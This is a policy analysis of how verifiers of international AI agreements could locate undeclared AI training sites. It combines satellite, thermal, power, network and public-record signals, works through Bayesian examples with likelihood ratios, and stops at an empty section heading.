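# Finding AI training sites by combining independent signals

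## What a verifier is looking for and what it can observe

Companies train large AI models by running thousands of specialised chips together for months. They keep the chips in data centers with heavy power supplies and cooling, the biggest of which are now among the largest construction projects in the world. If states agree to limit such training, each will want to know whether the others comply. The state or agency that checks is the verifier, and the company or state that runs a site is its operator. A verifier would have to check the sites that operators report and look for large sites that nobody has reported.

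Several sources of evidence, or channels, can help with that search: satellite photographs, heat images, electricity data, network traffic, records of where chips went, and witness accounts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten verification methods and ways to evade them, and concludes that "no single method is foolproof". It suggests combining methods so that one covers the gaps in another. How well this can work depends first on which signs of a training site can be observed.

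### What counts as a training site

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, defines an AI data center as one or more neighbouring buildings, as a rule of thumb less than 10 km apart, that share a hardware owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. A training site is an AI data center that its operator uses to train a model. The same data center may also be used to experiment on models or run them for customers, and the operator can switch between these uses without changing the buildings.

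A verifier is also concerned with size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls AI development large-scale when it takes thousands of high-end chips over several months, and counts the chips together even if one owner has spread them over many locations. It also distinguishes the cluster, meaning the computing equipment, from the data center that houses it. A known data center could therefore contain a cluster that nobody outside knows about.

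Analysts usually measure capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds thresholds in only four, which differ widely. One proposal would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s. Another would license clusters from 10¹⁸ operations a second and prohibit those above 10²⁰, or about 500 and 50,000 H100-equivalents if the operations are eight-bit.

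Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outside observation is close to its limit for sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that xAI used about 100,000 H100-equivalents to train Grok 4. The largest site by computing capacity, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million.

### Why large sites are hard to hide

AI training sites are hard to hide partly because their processors draw so much power in a small space. A standard rack of Nvidia's GB200 processors, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, draws more than 100 kilowatts, while racks in other data centers commonly draw 10. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which ordinary fans and air conditioning can't remove. Operators instead pipe liquid past the chips and release the heat outdoors through chillers with rows of fans or cooling towers that evaporate water. Backup diesel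 generators usually stand in a line beside the building, and a nearby substation connects it to the grid. Analysts at Epoch AI look for cooling equipment, generators and a substation together to try to tell a data center from a warehouse or factory in satellite images.

The cooling can also look too large for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is unusual.

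Construction also leaves traces. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres and had around 3,000 workers in July 2025, any of whom could talk about the project. Epoch AI puts the building time at around two years, but xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, which would leave a verifier only a few months to detect the work in progress.

Fibre links are a weaker sign. Many new sites are near fibre networks as well as power lines, but the heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the site. The traffic in and out (data sets arriving, saved copies of the model leaving) is modest and intermittent, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

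Even some big sites are exceptions. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less viable as chips draw more power in less space.

### From chips to megawatts

A treaty might set its limit in chips or in operations per second. A power meter measures megawatts, and a count of cooling fans indicates them indirectly, so the verifier has to convert megawatts into the treaty's unit.

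In a cluster of actual H100s, each chip draws up to 700 watts, the figure that Lynx Cortex, a set of online course notes, uses for the same calculation. The servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking, which Epoch AI includes by multiplying by 1.82, based on Nvidia's specifications for its DGX H100 server. Switches and management machines outside the servers add 14%. Finally, engineers account for cooling, lighting and electrical losses with peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE), which is the power capacity of the whole site divided by that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators.

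| Running total | Multiplier | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 700 W each | 7 MW | 70 MW |
| Complete servers | × 1.82 | 12.7 MW | 127 MW |
| All computing equipment | × 1.14 | 14.5 MW | 145 MW |
| Whole site | × 1.2 to 1.4 | 17–20 MW | 174–203 MW |

The factor of 1.82 may already cover some of the switches. Without the extra 14%, the totals fall to about 15–18 MW and 153–178 MW.

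Hardly anyone would build that cluster now. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. The H100-equivalent has become a unit for measuring computing capacity. Overheads have also changed. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI calculates 2.44 watts at the site for each watt in the chips (1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4), while the same steps give 2.9 for the H100.

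Existing sites are a better guide to what a verifier would find today. Epoch AI lists Stargate Abilene at 824 MW of computing equipment and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, or about 810 watts per H100-equivalent. The figure is 850 watts for Colossus 2 and about 1,270 watts for Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, and the data in Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* imply 1,190 watts. Including cooling, 10,000 H100-equivalents need roughly 10 to 15 MW, and 100,000 need roughly 100 to 150 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round 10 MW for 10,000, which is at the efficient end of that range. The per-unit figures depend in part on assumptions about which chips each owner installed, so they are less certain than they look.

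The power needed per H100-equivalent keeps falling. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or about 440 watts each. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 would need a site of only 5 MW or so, and a limit defined by computing capacity would apply to buildings that are increasingly hard to identify. Metered power will also be lower than these figures, because average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

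### Three questions about one place

Suppose a verifier has noticed a building with a great deal of cooling. It still has to answer three separate questions.

1. Is there a large data center here?
2. Does it hold AI chips?
3. Is anyone using them to train a model?

Cooling equipment, generators and a substation are strong evidence that a building is a data center, but much weaker evidence of what chips it contains. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Unusually dense cooling and a large, steady electrical load are hints of AI use, but cryptocurrency mines also have steady loads. The US government has identified 137 such mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW and some as large as 500 MW.

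Of the three questions, whether anyone is training a model is the hardest to answer from outside. Baker and colleagues describe "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used". Even with permits and company statements, Epoch AI sometimes can't establish who uses a data center, let alone what they use it for.

What a verifier needs to know depends on the rule it is enforcing. Wasil and colleagues distinguish unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training runs. A verifier can enforce a cap on the size of AI data centers if it knows what is in the building, but to enforce a limit on training it needs to know what the chips are doing.

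| Channel | Large data center? | AI chips? | Training? | Operator's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical images | Yes, from cooling, generators and substation | A hint, from dense cooling | No | Not for satellites; aircraft need access to the airspace |
| Thermal images | Yes, and whether it is running | No | No | Not for satellites |
| Power | Yes, as a large, steady load | No, since other industries have similar loads | Little from grid data; more from meters beside the chips | Grid data need the utility's help or espionage; meters on site need the operator |
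| Network | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Little from outside; traffic between chips could reveal it | Needed for devices that tap traffic between chips |
| Chip records | Sometimes, through deliveries | Yes, if the records lead to the site | No | Not for customs and sales records; built-in tracking needs rules on hardware |
| People | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not for whistleblowers; needed for formal interviews |

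A "yes" means that the channel can provide evidence on the question, but it doesn't measure how often the channel gets the answer right. People are the only channel with a "yes" in all three columns, but a verifier can't get an informant on request, as it can a satellite image.

Arms-control specialists use the term national technical means for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it can use without the other side's help. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence, because a state can pursue those alone too. Power data don't fit the term well, because a utility may hold the record a verifier wants, but if the operator is a hostile state, the utility probably answers to that state. An operator that generates its own electricity may not appear in the utility's records.

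### Declared and undeclared sites

Most verification schemes would start from declarations. Baker and colleagues propose that organisations confidentially report the large clusters they own or use, and that a verifier check whether the reports are accurate and complete. A site is declared if its operator has reported it, and undeclared if a rule required the operator to report it but the operator did not. A secret site is therefore not undeclared if no rule required its operator to report it.

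An operator could cheat on either side of that line. It could run a forbidden training job at a declared site, leave one cluster in a known data center off its declaration, or build an unreported site elsewhere.

At a declared site, the verifier knows the address and, if the agreement provides for it, can enter. Inspectors can examine the chips, install cameras and power meters, and rerun samples of the declared work. If doubts remain, the agreement can require the operator to switch off the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this kind of monitoring still works, at higher cost, when the limit drops to small clusters, because it is done chip by chip.

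A search for undeclared sites begins with a candidate set, meaning all the places that could still be AI training sites given the evidence so far. That set is large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which Pilz and Heim thought was probably too low. Above 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Neither count includes the smelters, paper mills, chip factories and hospital campuses whose electrical loads can look much like a data center's.

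An inspector can confirm that a site complies by examining it, but showing that no undeclared site exists requires evidence about everywhere else. A search that finds nothing supports that conclusion only to the extent that it would have found a site if one existed.

Epoch AI publishes a catalogue of 96 data centers, which it estimates held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026 (90% interval: 30% to 79%). Most of the sites are in the United States, where companies announce their projects and local governments publish permits. Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites and doesn't claim to have looked everywhere, so the capacity missing from the catalogue isn't evidence of concealment. A verifier would need much better coverage and would be looking for operators who publish nothing.

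A rational cheat picks the route where detection is least likely, so Baker and colleagues infer that the whole regime is about as strong as its weakest check. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to be the first check to fail as limits get lower. They think the problem could be contained if the parties tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, because the search would then have to cover only the chips that existed when the agreement began.

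### Whether any agreement requires such a search

No agreement in force in early December 2026 appears to require one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two countries agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November. It concerns the technology's risks and benefits, and Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that they also agreed to a line of communication for incidents. In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that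 understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Other recent texts propose less intrusive measures. The White House accord that six American technology companies signed in September creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The accord's milestones, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (December 3, 2026), concern auditors, board committees and internal controls. A French-led declaration on AI safety promises more information sharing and is also non-binding, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

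The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is a treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from the Council's member states. In September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. A state can look for training sites without a treaty, using its own satellites and informants, and for now any search would have to take that form.

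## How separate signals shorten a list of suspected sites

A state that searches with its own satellites and informants will rarely get proof from either. It will mostly get hints, such as a building with more cooling than it should need or an electrical load that hardly drops at night. How much a hint should count depends on how often it appears at training sites and how often elsewhere. Engineers who build sensor networks and doctors who order several tests for one patient have the same problem, and most of the arithmetic below comes from them.

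### Detection, false alarms and base rates

A channel's detection rate is the share of training sites that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other sites that it flags. Both are needed to judge a channel, since one that flagged every building would have a perfect detection rate but wouldn't shorten the list.

Few figures have been published for AI sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a program by Joshua Clymer for spotting data centers in satellite images found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. They don't give the share of ordinary buildings it flagged, so a verifier can't work out how suspicious to be of a flagged building. The result does show that a detection rate applies only to sites in a certain size range.

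The verifier also needs the base rate, which is the share of all candidate places that are training sites. In an invented example, a region has 10,000 large buildings and 10 of them are training sites, so the base rate is 1 in 1,000. Satellite imagery flags 90% of the training sites, which is 9 buildings, and 5% of the other buildings, which is about 500. More than 98% of the roughly 509 flagged buildings are therefore false alarms, even though the imagery is wrong about only 5% of ordinary buildings.

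Now add power data and network data, with these rates:

| Channel | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio, flag | Likelihood ratio, no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery | 90% | 5% | 18 | 0.11 |
| Power | 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.22 |
| Network | 70% | 10% | 7 | 0.33 |

All these rates are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The network figures are probably much too generous, because so little of a training run's traffic leaves the site.

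### Bayes' rule in odds form

The likelihood ratios in the table measure how much each result should change the verifier's opinion. A likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation at a training site divided by its probability at any other site. It is 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18, for an imagery flag and 0.1 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.11, for the absence of one. An observation with a ratio above 1 makes it more likely that the site is a training site, one with a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and one with a ratio of 1 carries no information.

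Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the number of training sites for each other site. Before any observation, the odds for a building in the example are 10 to 9,990, or about 1 to 1,000. These are the prior odds. The odds after the observations are the posterior odds, and the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × likelihood ratio 3

If all three channels flag a building, the ratios multiply to 18 × 8 × 7 = 1,008. This raises the odds that the building is a training site from about 1:1,000 to about 1:1, or a 50% chance. The strongest channel alone would raise the chance to only about 2%.

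The multiplication is valid only if the channels are conditionally independent, meaning that among sites of the same kind, one channel's result doesn't help predict another's. Across all 10,000 buildings the channels do tend to agree, because each flags training sites more often than other buildings, but they must have no other reason to agree. Koopmanschap and Barten call imagery and power independent because a site that looks like an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of power, and vice versa. This is plausible, but they haven't measured it. If both channels tend to flag the same innocent buildings, simple multiplication overstates the evidence. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives the general formulas, which use the second test's rates among cases with a given result on the first.

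Even if the signals are independent, the result depends heavily on the inputs. If only one of the 10,000 buildings were a training site, a building with the same three flags would have about a 1 in 11 chance of being it. Raising imagery's false-alarm rate from 5% to 10% halves the final odds, whereas lowering its detection rate by five percentage points reduces them by only about 6%. A verifier therefore has to study ordinary buildings at least as carefully as data centers.

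The ratios also depend on what the verifier compares training sites with. Suppose the verifier started from a list of the world's data centers above 10 MW, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts at about 500, and 10 of them were training sites. The prior odds would be 1 to 49, much better than 1 to 1,000. But nearly all of the other 490 would have large cooling systems too, so an imagery flag would have a ratio close to 1. The ratio of 18 comes from comparing training sites with large buildings in general, most of which are warehouses, shops and the like.

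### Requiring every flag or accepting any flag

A verifier has to turn these results into a list of places to investigate. One simple rule is to list a building only if every channel flags it. In the example, that leaves about 5 of the 10 training sites and 5 other buildings. The list is short, but it misses about half the training sites because the combined detection rate is only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Each further channel would lower that rate.

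The opposite rule is to list a building if any channel flags it. This rule misses a training site only if all three channels miss it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6%, so it catches 99.4% of training sites. It also lists about 2,300 other buildings, because each channel adds its own false alarms.

Doctors face the same choice when they give a patient two tests, and they call the strict rule "believe the negative" and the lenient one "believe the positive". *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives a limit for each. If a verifier accepts either flag, the false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the two separate rates. If it requires both, the detection rate can't fall below the sum of the two detection rates minus 1. For imagery and power, this means a false-alarm rate of at most 15% under the lenient rule and a detection rate of at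 least 70% under the strict one. The independent channels in the example come out at 14.5% and 72%. The limits hold whether or not the channels are independent, so a verifier can rely on them before it knows how the channels are related.

### Ranking instead of voting

Both rules throw information away. A building flagged by imagery and power but not by the network channel is much more suspicious than one flagged only by the network channel, yet the strict rule drops both buildings and the lenient rule lists both.

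The verifier can instead multiply the likelihood ratios for each building, including the ratios below 1 for channels that detected nothing, and sort the buildings by the result. Three yes-or-no channels give eight possible combinations. The table lists the average number of buildings in each, from most to least suspicious.

| Channels that flag the building | Combined likelihood ratio | Buildings | Training sites among them | Running total: buildings | Running total: training sites |
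|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery, power and network | 1,008 | 10 | 5.0 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Imagery and power | 48 | 47 | 2.2 | 57 | 7.2 |
| Imagery and network | 28 | 46 | 1.3 | 103 | 8.5 |
| Power and network | 5.9 | 95 | 0.6 | 199 | 9.0 |
| Imagery only | 1.3 | 405 | 0.5 | 604 | 9.6 |
| Power only | 0.28 | 854 | 0.2 | 1,458 | 9.8 |
| Network only | 0.16 | 854 | 0.1 | 2,313 | 9.9 |
| None | 0.008 | 7,687 | 0.06 | 10,000 | 10.0 |

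The strict rule keeps only the buildings in the first row, and the lenient rule keeps those in the first seven. A verifier that ranks the buildings can choose any cutoff. If it keeps the first two rows, it cuts the candidate set by more than 99%, to 57 buildings that include about 7 of the 10 training sites.

The verifier can also use the table to help decide when to stop visiting buildings. For each training site it found, it would have to visit about 22 buildings in the second row, 37 in the third, 170 in the fourth and 750 in the fifth. The bottom row holds the 7,687 buildings that no channel flagged. They contain 0.06 training sites on average, so there is roughly a 1 in 17 chance that they contain any. The verifier can set aside these buildings, three-quarters of the region's total, at that small risk.

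Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no method does better than this with the same observations. Suppose the verifier will accept about 50 false alarms and wants to catch as many training sites as it can. Each group of buildings it could add to the list contains some share of all the training sites and some share of all the other buildings. The likelihood ratio is the first share divided by the second, so the verifier should add the group with the highest ratio, then the next highest, until it reaches its limit on false alarms. In the example, that happens at the end of the second row. No other list with the same number of false alarms would catch more training sites on average. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* uses the same result to show that ranking patients by likelihood ratio is the best way to combine two tests, and works through a trial that used both MRI and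 CT scans to look for lung cancer.

The Chair–Varshney rule is a version of this method for networks of sensors that each report only yes or no. It adds the logarithms of the ratios, which gives the same ranking as multiplying the ratios. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) explains that this amounts to a vote in which more reliable sensors have more weight. In the example, the combined ratio is 171 times higher with an imagery flag than without one, compared with 36 times for power and 21 times for the network channel. A missing network flag therefore lowers the ratio least, which is why buildings flagged by only imagery and power rank second.

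Counting flags is less work. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* that counting gives the same order as the Chair–Varshney rule when the sensors are independent and equally reliable. When they aren't, the only reason to weight flags equally is convenience. Counting still does fairly well here. If the verifier requires at least two flags, it gets the first four rows, with 199 buildings and 9 training sites. But if it can look at only 57 buildings, it would have to take the 10 with three flags and choose 47 at random from the 189 with two. It would then find about 6 training sites instead of 7.

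### What a verifier needs to know to rank buildings

According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), the Chair–Varshney rule requires knowing the sensors' error rates, the prior probabilities and how serious each kind of mistake is. A verifier won't know the prior probability, because it doesn't know how many undeclared sites exist. It can still rank the buildings if they all have the same prior odds, because those odds multiply every score by the same amount. The verifier can then choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, as in the Neyman–Pearson method, and list buildings from the top of the ranking until it reaches that rate. It would still need the prior probability to estimate how many of the 57 buildings are training sites.

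The error rates are harder to do without. Ranking helps because it weights each channel by how informative it is, and badly wrong rates may give the most weight to the wrong channel. A verifier could estimate detection rates from declared data centers and false-alarm rates from a random sample of ordinary buildings. A serious limitation is that these estimates would apply to operators who aren't hiding anything.

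Some data will also be missing. Clouds may cover a building on every satellite pass, or a utility may refuse to hand over its records. A channel with no data should get a ratio of 1, as long as the data are no more likely to be missing at a training site than elsewhere. Treating missing power data as the absence of a power flag would wrongly multiply the building's odds by 0.22. Abdelkader and colleagues similarly note that counting rules need a new threshold whenever some sensors don't report.

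Yes-or-no reports discard information about the strength of each signal. A small building with twenty cooling towers is more suspicious than one with two, but both get the same imagery flag. Abdelkader and colleagues explain that a center usually detects more when sensors send it their measurements instead of a single yes or no, especially when signals are weak. Sensor networks often send only the yes or no to save battery power and bandwidth. A verifier studying a few hundred buildings doesn't have these constraints, so its imagery analysts could report a likelihood ratio for each building instead of a flag.

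### Using cheap channels to aim expensive ones

So far we have assumed that every channel covers every building, but in practice that would waste money. A satellite can photograph a whole region, whereas someone has to request, buy or steal power records one customer at a time. Verifiers can instead use a cheap, wide channel to choose which buildings to check with an expensive, narrow one, a method known as cueing.

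Suppose images cost 1 unit per building, power records 10 and network data 50. Collecting everything for all 10,000 buildings would cost 610,000 units. If the verifier starts with images, it spends 10,000 units on them, then buys power records for only the 509 buildings flagged in the images. The power records narrow those to 57, and the verifier buys network data only for them. The total is about 18,000 units. If the verifier started with network data and finished with images, it would spend about 510,000.

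The order of the channels changes only how much the verifier spends. Both sequences end with the same 10 buildings at odds of about 1 to 1, because 18 × 8 × 7 is 1,008 in any order.

A verifier doesn't have to collect data from every channel. The 57 buildings in the first two rows of the ranking are the ones that both imagery and power data flagged. A verifier with enough inspectors for all 57 has no use for network data at that stage. If it can inspect only 10, network data would raise the number of training sites it finds from about 1 to about 5.

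Cueing can miss training sites, and the final odds don't show this. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* points out that under the strict rule, testing stops at the first negative result. In the example, imagery misses one of the 10 training sites, so no later channel examines it, however obvious its power use might be. The usual remedy is to make the first channel more lenient. If analysts flagged anything remotely suspicious, imagery might catch 98% of training sites with a false-alarm rate of 20%. About 2,000 buildings would then go on to the power check instead of 509, which is affordable if power records are cheap enough. The verifier could also check a random sample of the buildings it had dropped.

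Koopmanschap and Barten recommend satellites as a first filter for sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, with other channels to back them up. They place sensors that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions last. Someone has to install these near the suspected building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a region. Baker and colleagues also think satellite and aerial images would be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

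The cue can also come from documents. When Epoch AI can't find a data center in published satellite images, its analysts use AI tools to search for texts such as permit applications, which often contain a more precise address. They then study images of that spot to estimate when the land was cleared and when the roofs went on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also describes images as an added source of independent information that can make existing lists of data centers more credible. If an operator publishes nothing, the verifier has to start with one of the wide channels.

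### The argument from layers

In the best-known version of this reasoning for AI agreements, which is qualitative, Wasil and colleagues compare a set of verification methods to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but in different places, so a violation that slips through one slice will probably hit another.

Their comparison includes a table of each method's main weaknesses and other methods that could make up for them. An operator can hide a data center from satellites by building it underground, but a large one still needs electricity, which energy monitoring might detect. Customs records don't cover chips that a country makes for itself, but inspectors at its chip factories could check how many it produces. A whistleblower may be mistaken or lying, so intelligence services can look for other evidence of the claim.

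A second channel can make up for missed sites or for false alarms, but a verifier that applies the same rule to every building has to choose which. Under a lenient rule, the verifier acts on an energy flag even when imagery finds nothing, so energy monitoring can catch the underground data center. A strict rule makes the verifier wait for a second source, such as intelligence services, which helps it avoid acting on the mistaken whistleblower's report.

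The Swiss cheese picture accounts for missed sites but not for ordinary buildings flagged by mistake. Each extra slice stops a few more violations, so adding slices always looks like an improvement. Wasil and colleagues' table of weaknesses mentions false positives only once, for chips that automatically report forbidden uses.

Suppose the example had a fourth channel, with a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Under the lenient rule, the share of training sites that the verifier catches would rise from 99.4% to 99.7%, a gain of 0.03 sites, with about 770 more false alarms. The same channel would be well worth having for a verifier that ranks its buildings. It would flag about 3 of the 10 buildings that the first three channels all flagged, and 5 out of 6 buildings with all four flags would be training sites.

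## The view that outside observation can find large sites

Some analysts think that satellite images, power data and public records are already enough to find the biggest AI data centers and estimate their size, regardless of what the operators disclose. They base this view on the visible signs of scale described earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) identifies cooling equipment as the hardest of these to hide.

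The main evidence for this view is Epoch AI's catalogue. Its analysts buy commercial images, read permits and search the web, and by the end of November 2026 the catalogue covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of computing equipment. A government verifier would have better satellites and might also obtain power records that researchers cannot buy, so it should do at least as well against the same operators. This evidence is limited because few of those operators seem to have been hiding anything.

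### Optical images

The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph land often, and their images are free. Each pixel is ten metres wide, which is enough to make out cleared ground, a new road or a very large roof. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an analyst needs pixels of 50 centimetres or less to identify the equipment around a data center, and Epoch AI wants 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so one pass over a million square kilometres, roughly the area of Egypt, would cost about $15 million even at the lowest price.

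Analysts therefore scan wide areas for disturbed ground and look closely only where they find some. Epoch AI did this in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in the county. Its analysts searched a large part of it in Google Earth and noticed a big patch of freshly cleared land, where the buildings matched the design of an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

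Images are most informative during construction. Before the roof goes on, the foundations can show how the operator plans to arrange its rows of racks. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using this layout to estimate capacity. Once the building is finished, its exterior hardly changes, and cars in the car park show only that staff are there. A verifier with an archive of images could still examine the construction stage, even if it first suspected the building years later.

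Some lookalikes are easy to rule out. A huge building with nothing but trucks and loading bays along its edges is probably a warehouse. Substations are a less reliable clue, because in China and the United Arab Emirates they are often inside plain buildings, and a substation next to a data hall may serve another customer.

Free satellites also record night-time light and vegetation. In *Towards A Comprehensive Assessment of AI's Environmental Impact*, Chakraborty (2024) studied the area around Arcola, Virginia, which had six data centers and six more proposed. Night-time light there rose about tenfold over the period studied, and vegetation declined. Chakraborty warns that data centers can't account for all of either change. A verifier could use such data to see where someone is building, but a housing estate or shopping center would probably have much the same effect.

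### Thermal images

A finished data center may still be empty. Thermal satellites can help show whether it is in use by measuring the heat from its chillers, transformers and roof.

SatVu, a British company, sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres. In December 2025 it released one of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). The company said the image made clear which parts of the site were active and which were dormant, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that heat can reveal the start of operations days or weeks before any announcement. The company is advertising its own service and gives no error rates. It also promises monitoring regardless of weather, although clouds block thermal infrared much as they block visible light.

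The Rockdale site is a bitcoin mine, so the image also illustrates that a verifier can use heat to detect that machines are running, but not to tell whether they are training AI models.

Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest checking how a site's temperature changes over a day. A data center may stay within a narrow range because its chips run constantly, unlike an office or a factory that closes at night. A verifier would need images taken by day and by night, and a bitcoin mine would probably still be mistaken for a data center. Repeated images may become easier to get. SatVu launched a second satellite in March 2026, and DataCentreNews UK reports the company's claim that a future constellation could pass over a site up to 20 times a day.

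Ordinary satellite photographs can also sometimes show whether a building is operating. Satellite cameras usually record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry about a campus in Inner Mongolia, uses these smears to date the start of operations at the first building to June 2025. In March 2026, Epoch AI's analysts saw water vapour above that building's cooling towers but none above a second building's, which still had a crane over it. They judged that the second building wasn't yet running at full capacity. Two months later, its fans left the same smears in the pictures, and cars were parked in front.

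### Power and permits

In the United States, an operator usually needs an air quality permit for its backup diesel generators. The permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup to carry the site's peak load, so their total capacity is a fair first estimate of the site's power. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than the peak, and increasingly so at the largest AI sites, where the permit alone would give too low an estimate. Permit applications can also contain blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings.

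Other companies and agencies also disclose information about sites. MISO, which runs the electricity grid in much of the central United States, reported large new loads in 2024, many of them data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest watching the suppliers of specialized data center components, whose statements could reveal a site that its operator hasn't mentioned. Epoch AI has used a similar source, a contractor called Mortensen that discussed its work on Hyperion, Meta's site in Louisiana.

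A verifier can't count on any of this in a hostile country. An operator that generates its own electricity may leave no utility record, but its generating equipment is visible. To start up Colossus 2, xAI installed gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's reasoning that the battery facility looked complete and the turbines looked connected, which, together with Elon Musk's earlier posts, suggested that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors were running at the site.

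Scher and Thiergart note, however, that some naval reactors can generate up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state might be able to power a large site without a grid connection or a field of turbines. Koopmanschap and Barten add that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power may make off-grid sites common. A large building with no utility record would then be less suspicious than it is now.

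### Network data

Network data is the weakest part of the case. Nobody seems to have published a test in which analysts located a training site from network data alone, and apparently nobody has measured detection or false-alarm rates. Koopmanschap and Barten describe in general terms how intelligence services could look for traffic patterns typical of large training runs. Scher and Thiergart note that states already intercept communications and might target AI developers, data centers and chip producers. The discussion below is therefore based mostly on expectations.

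- **Fibre routes.** A new cable to a remote building could be a useful hint, and someone may need a permit to lay it. In and around cities there is fibre near almost everything.
- **Routing records.** The networks that make up the internet announce to each other which blocks of addresses they carry, and several public archives store these announcements. A new data center operator might appear there. A company that already runs a network can connect one more building without changing anything in the public record.
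- **Traffic volume.** Measuring this requires access to a carrier's equipment. The result would also be ambiguous, because a site that serves millions of customers may exchange far more data with the outside than one that trains a model.

A search for buildings with a very large electrical load and very little traffic might find training sites, but it would also find bitcoin mines.

Network traffic could be more informative if an operator trains one model at several sites. Google trained its Gemini models this way, and the chips in different data centers had to keep exchanging results during the run. Regular heavy traffic between two suspected sites could therefore be evidence that they are training a model together. But researchers are developing methods that let sites exchange results less often, which would weaken the signal. Until someone measures the error rates, a verifier should probably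 treat most network observations as having a likelihood ratio close to 1. In practice, the case for outside observation therefore depends on images, power and public records.

### How Epoch AI gets from a news report to a chip count

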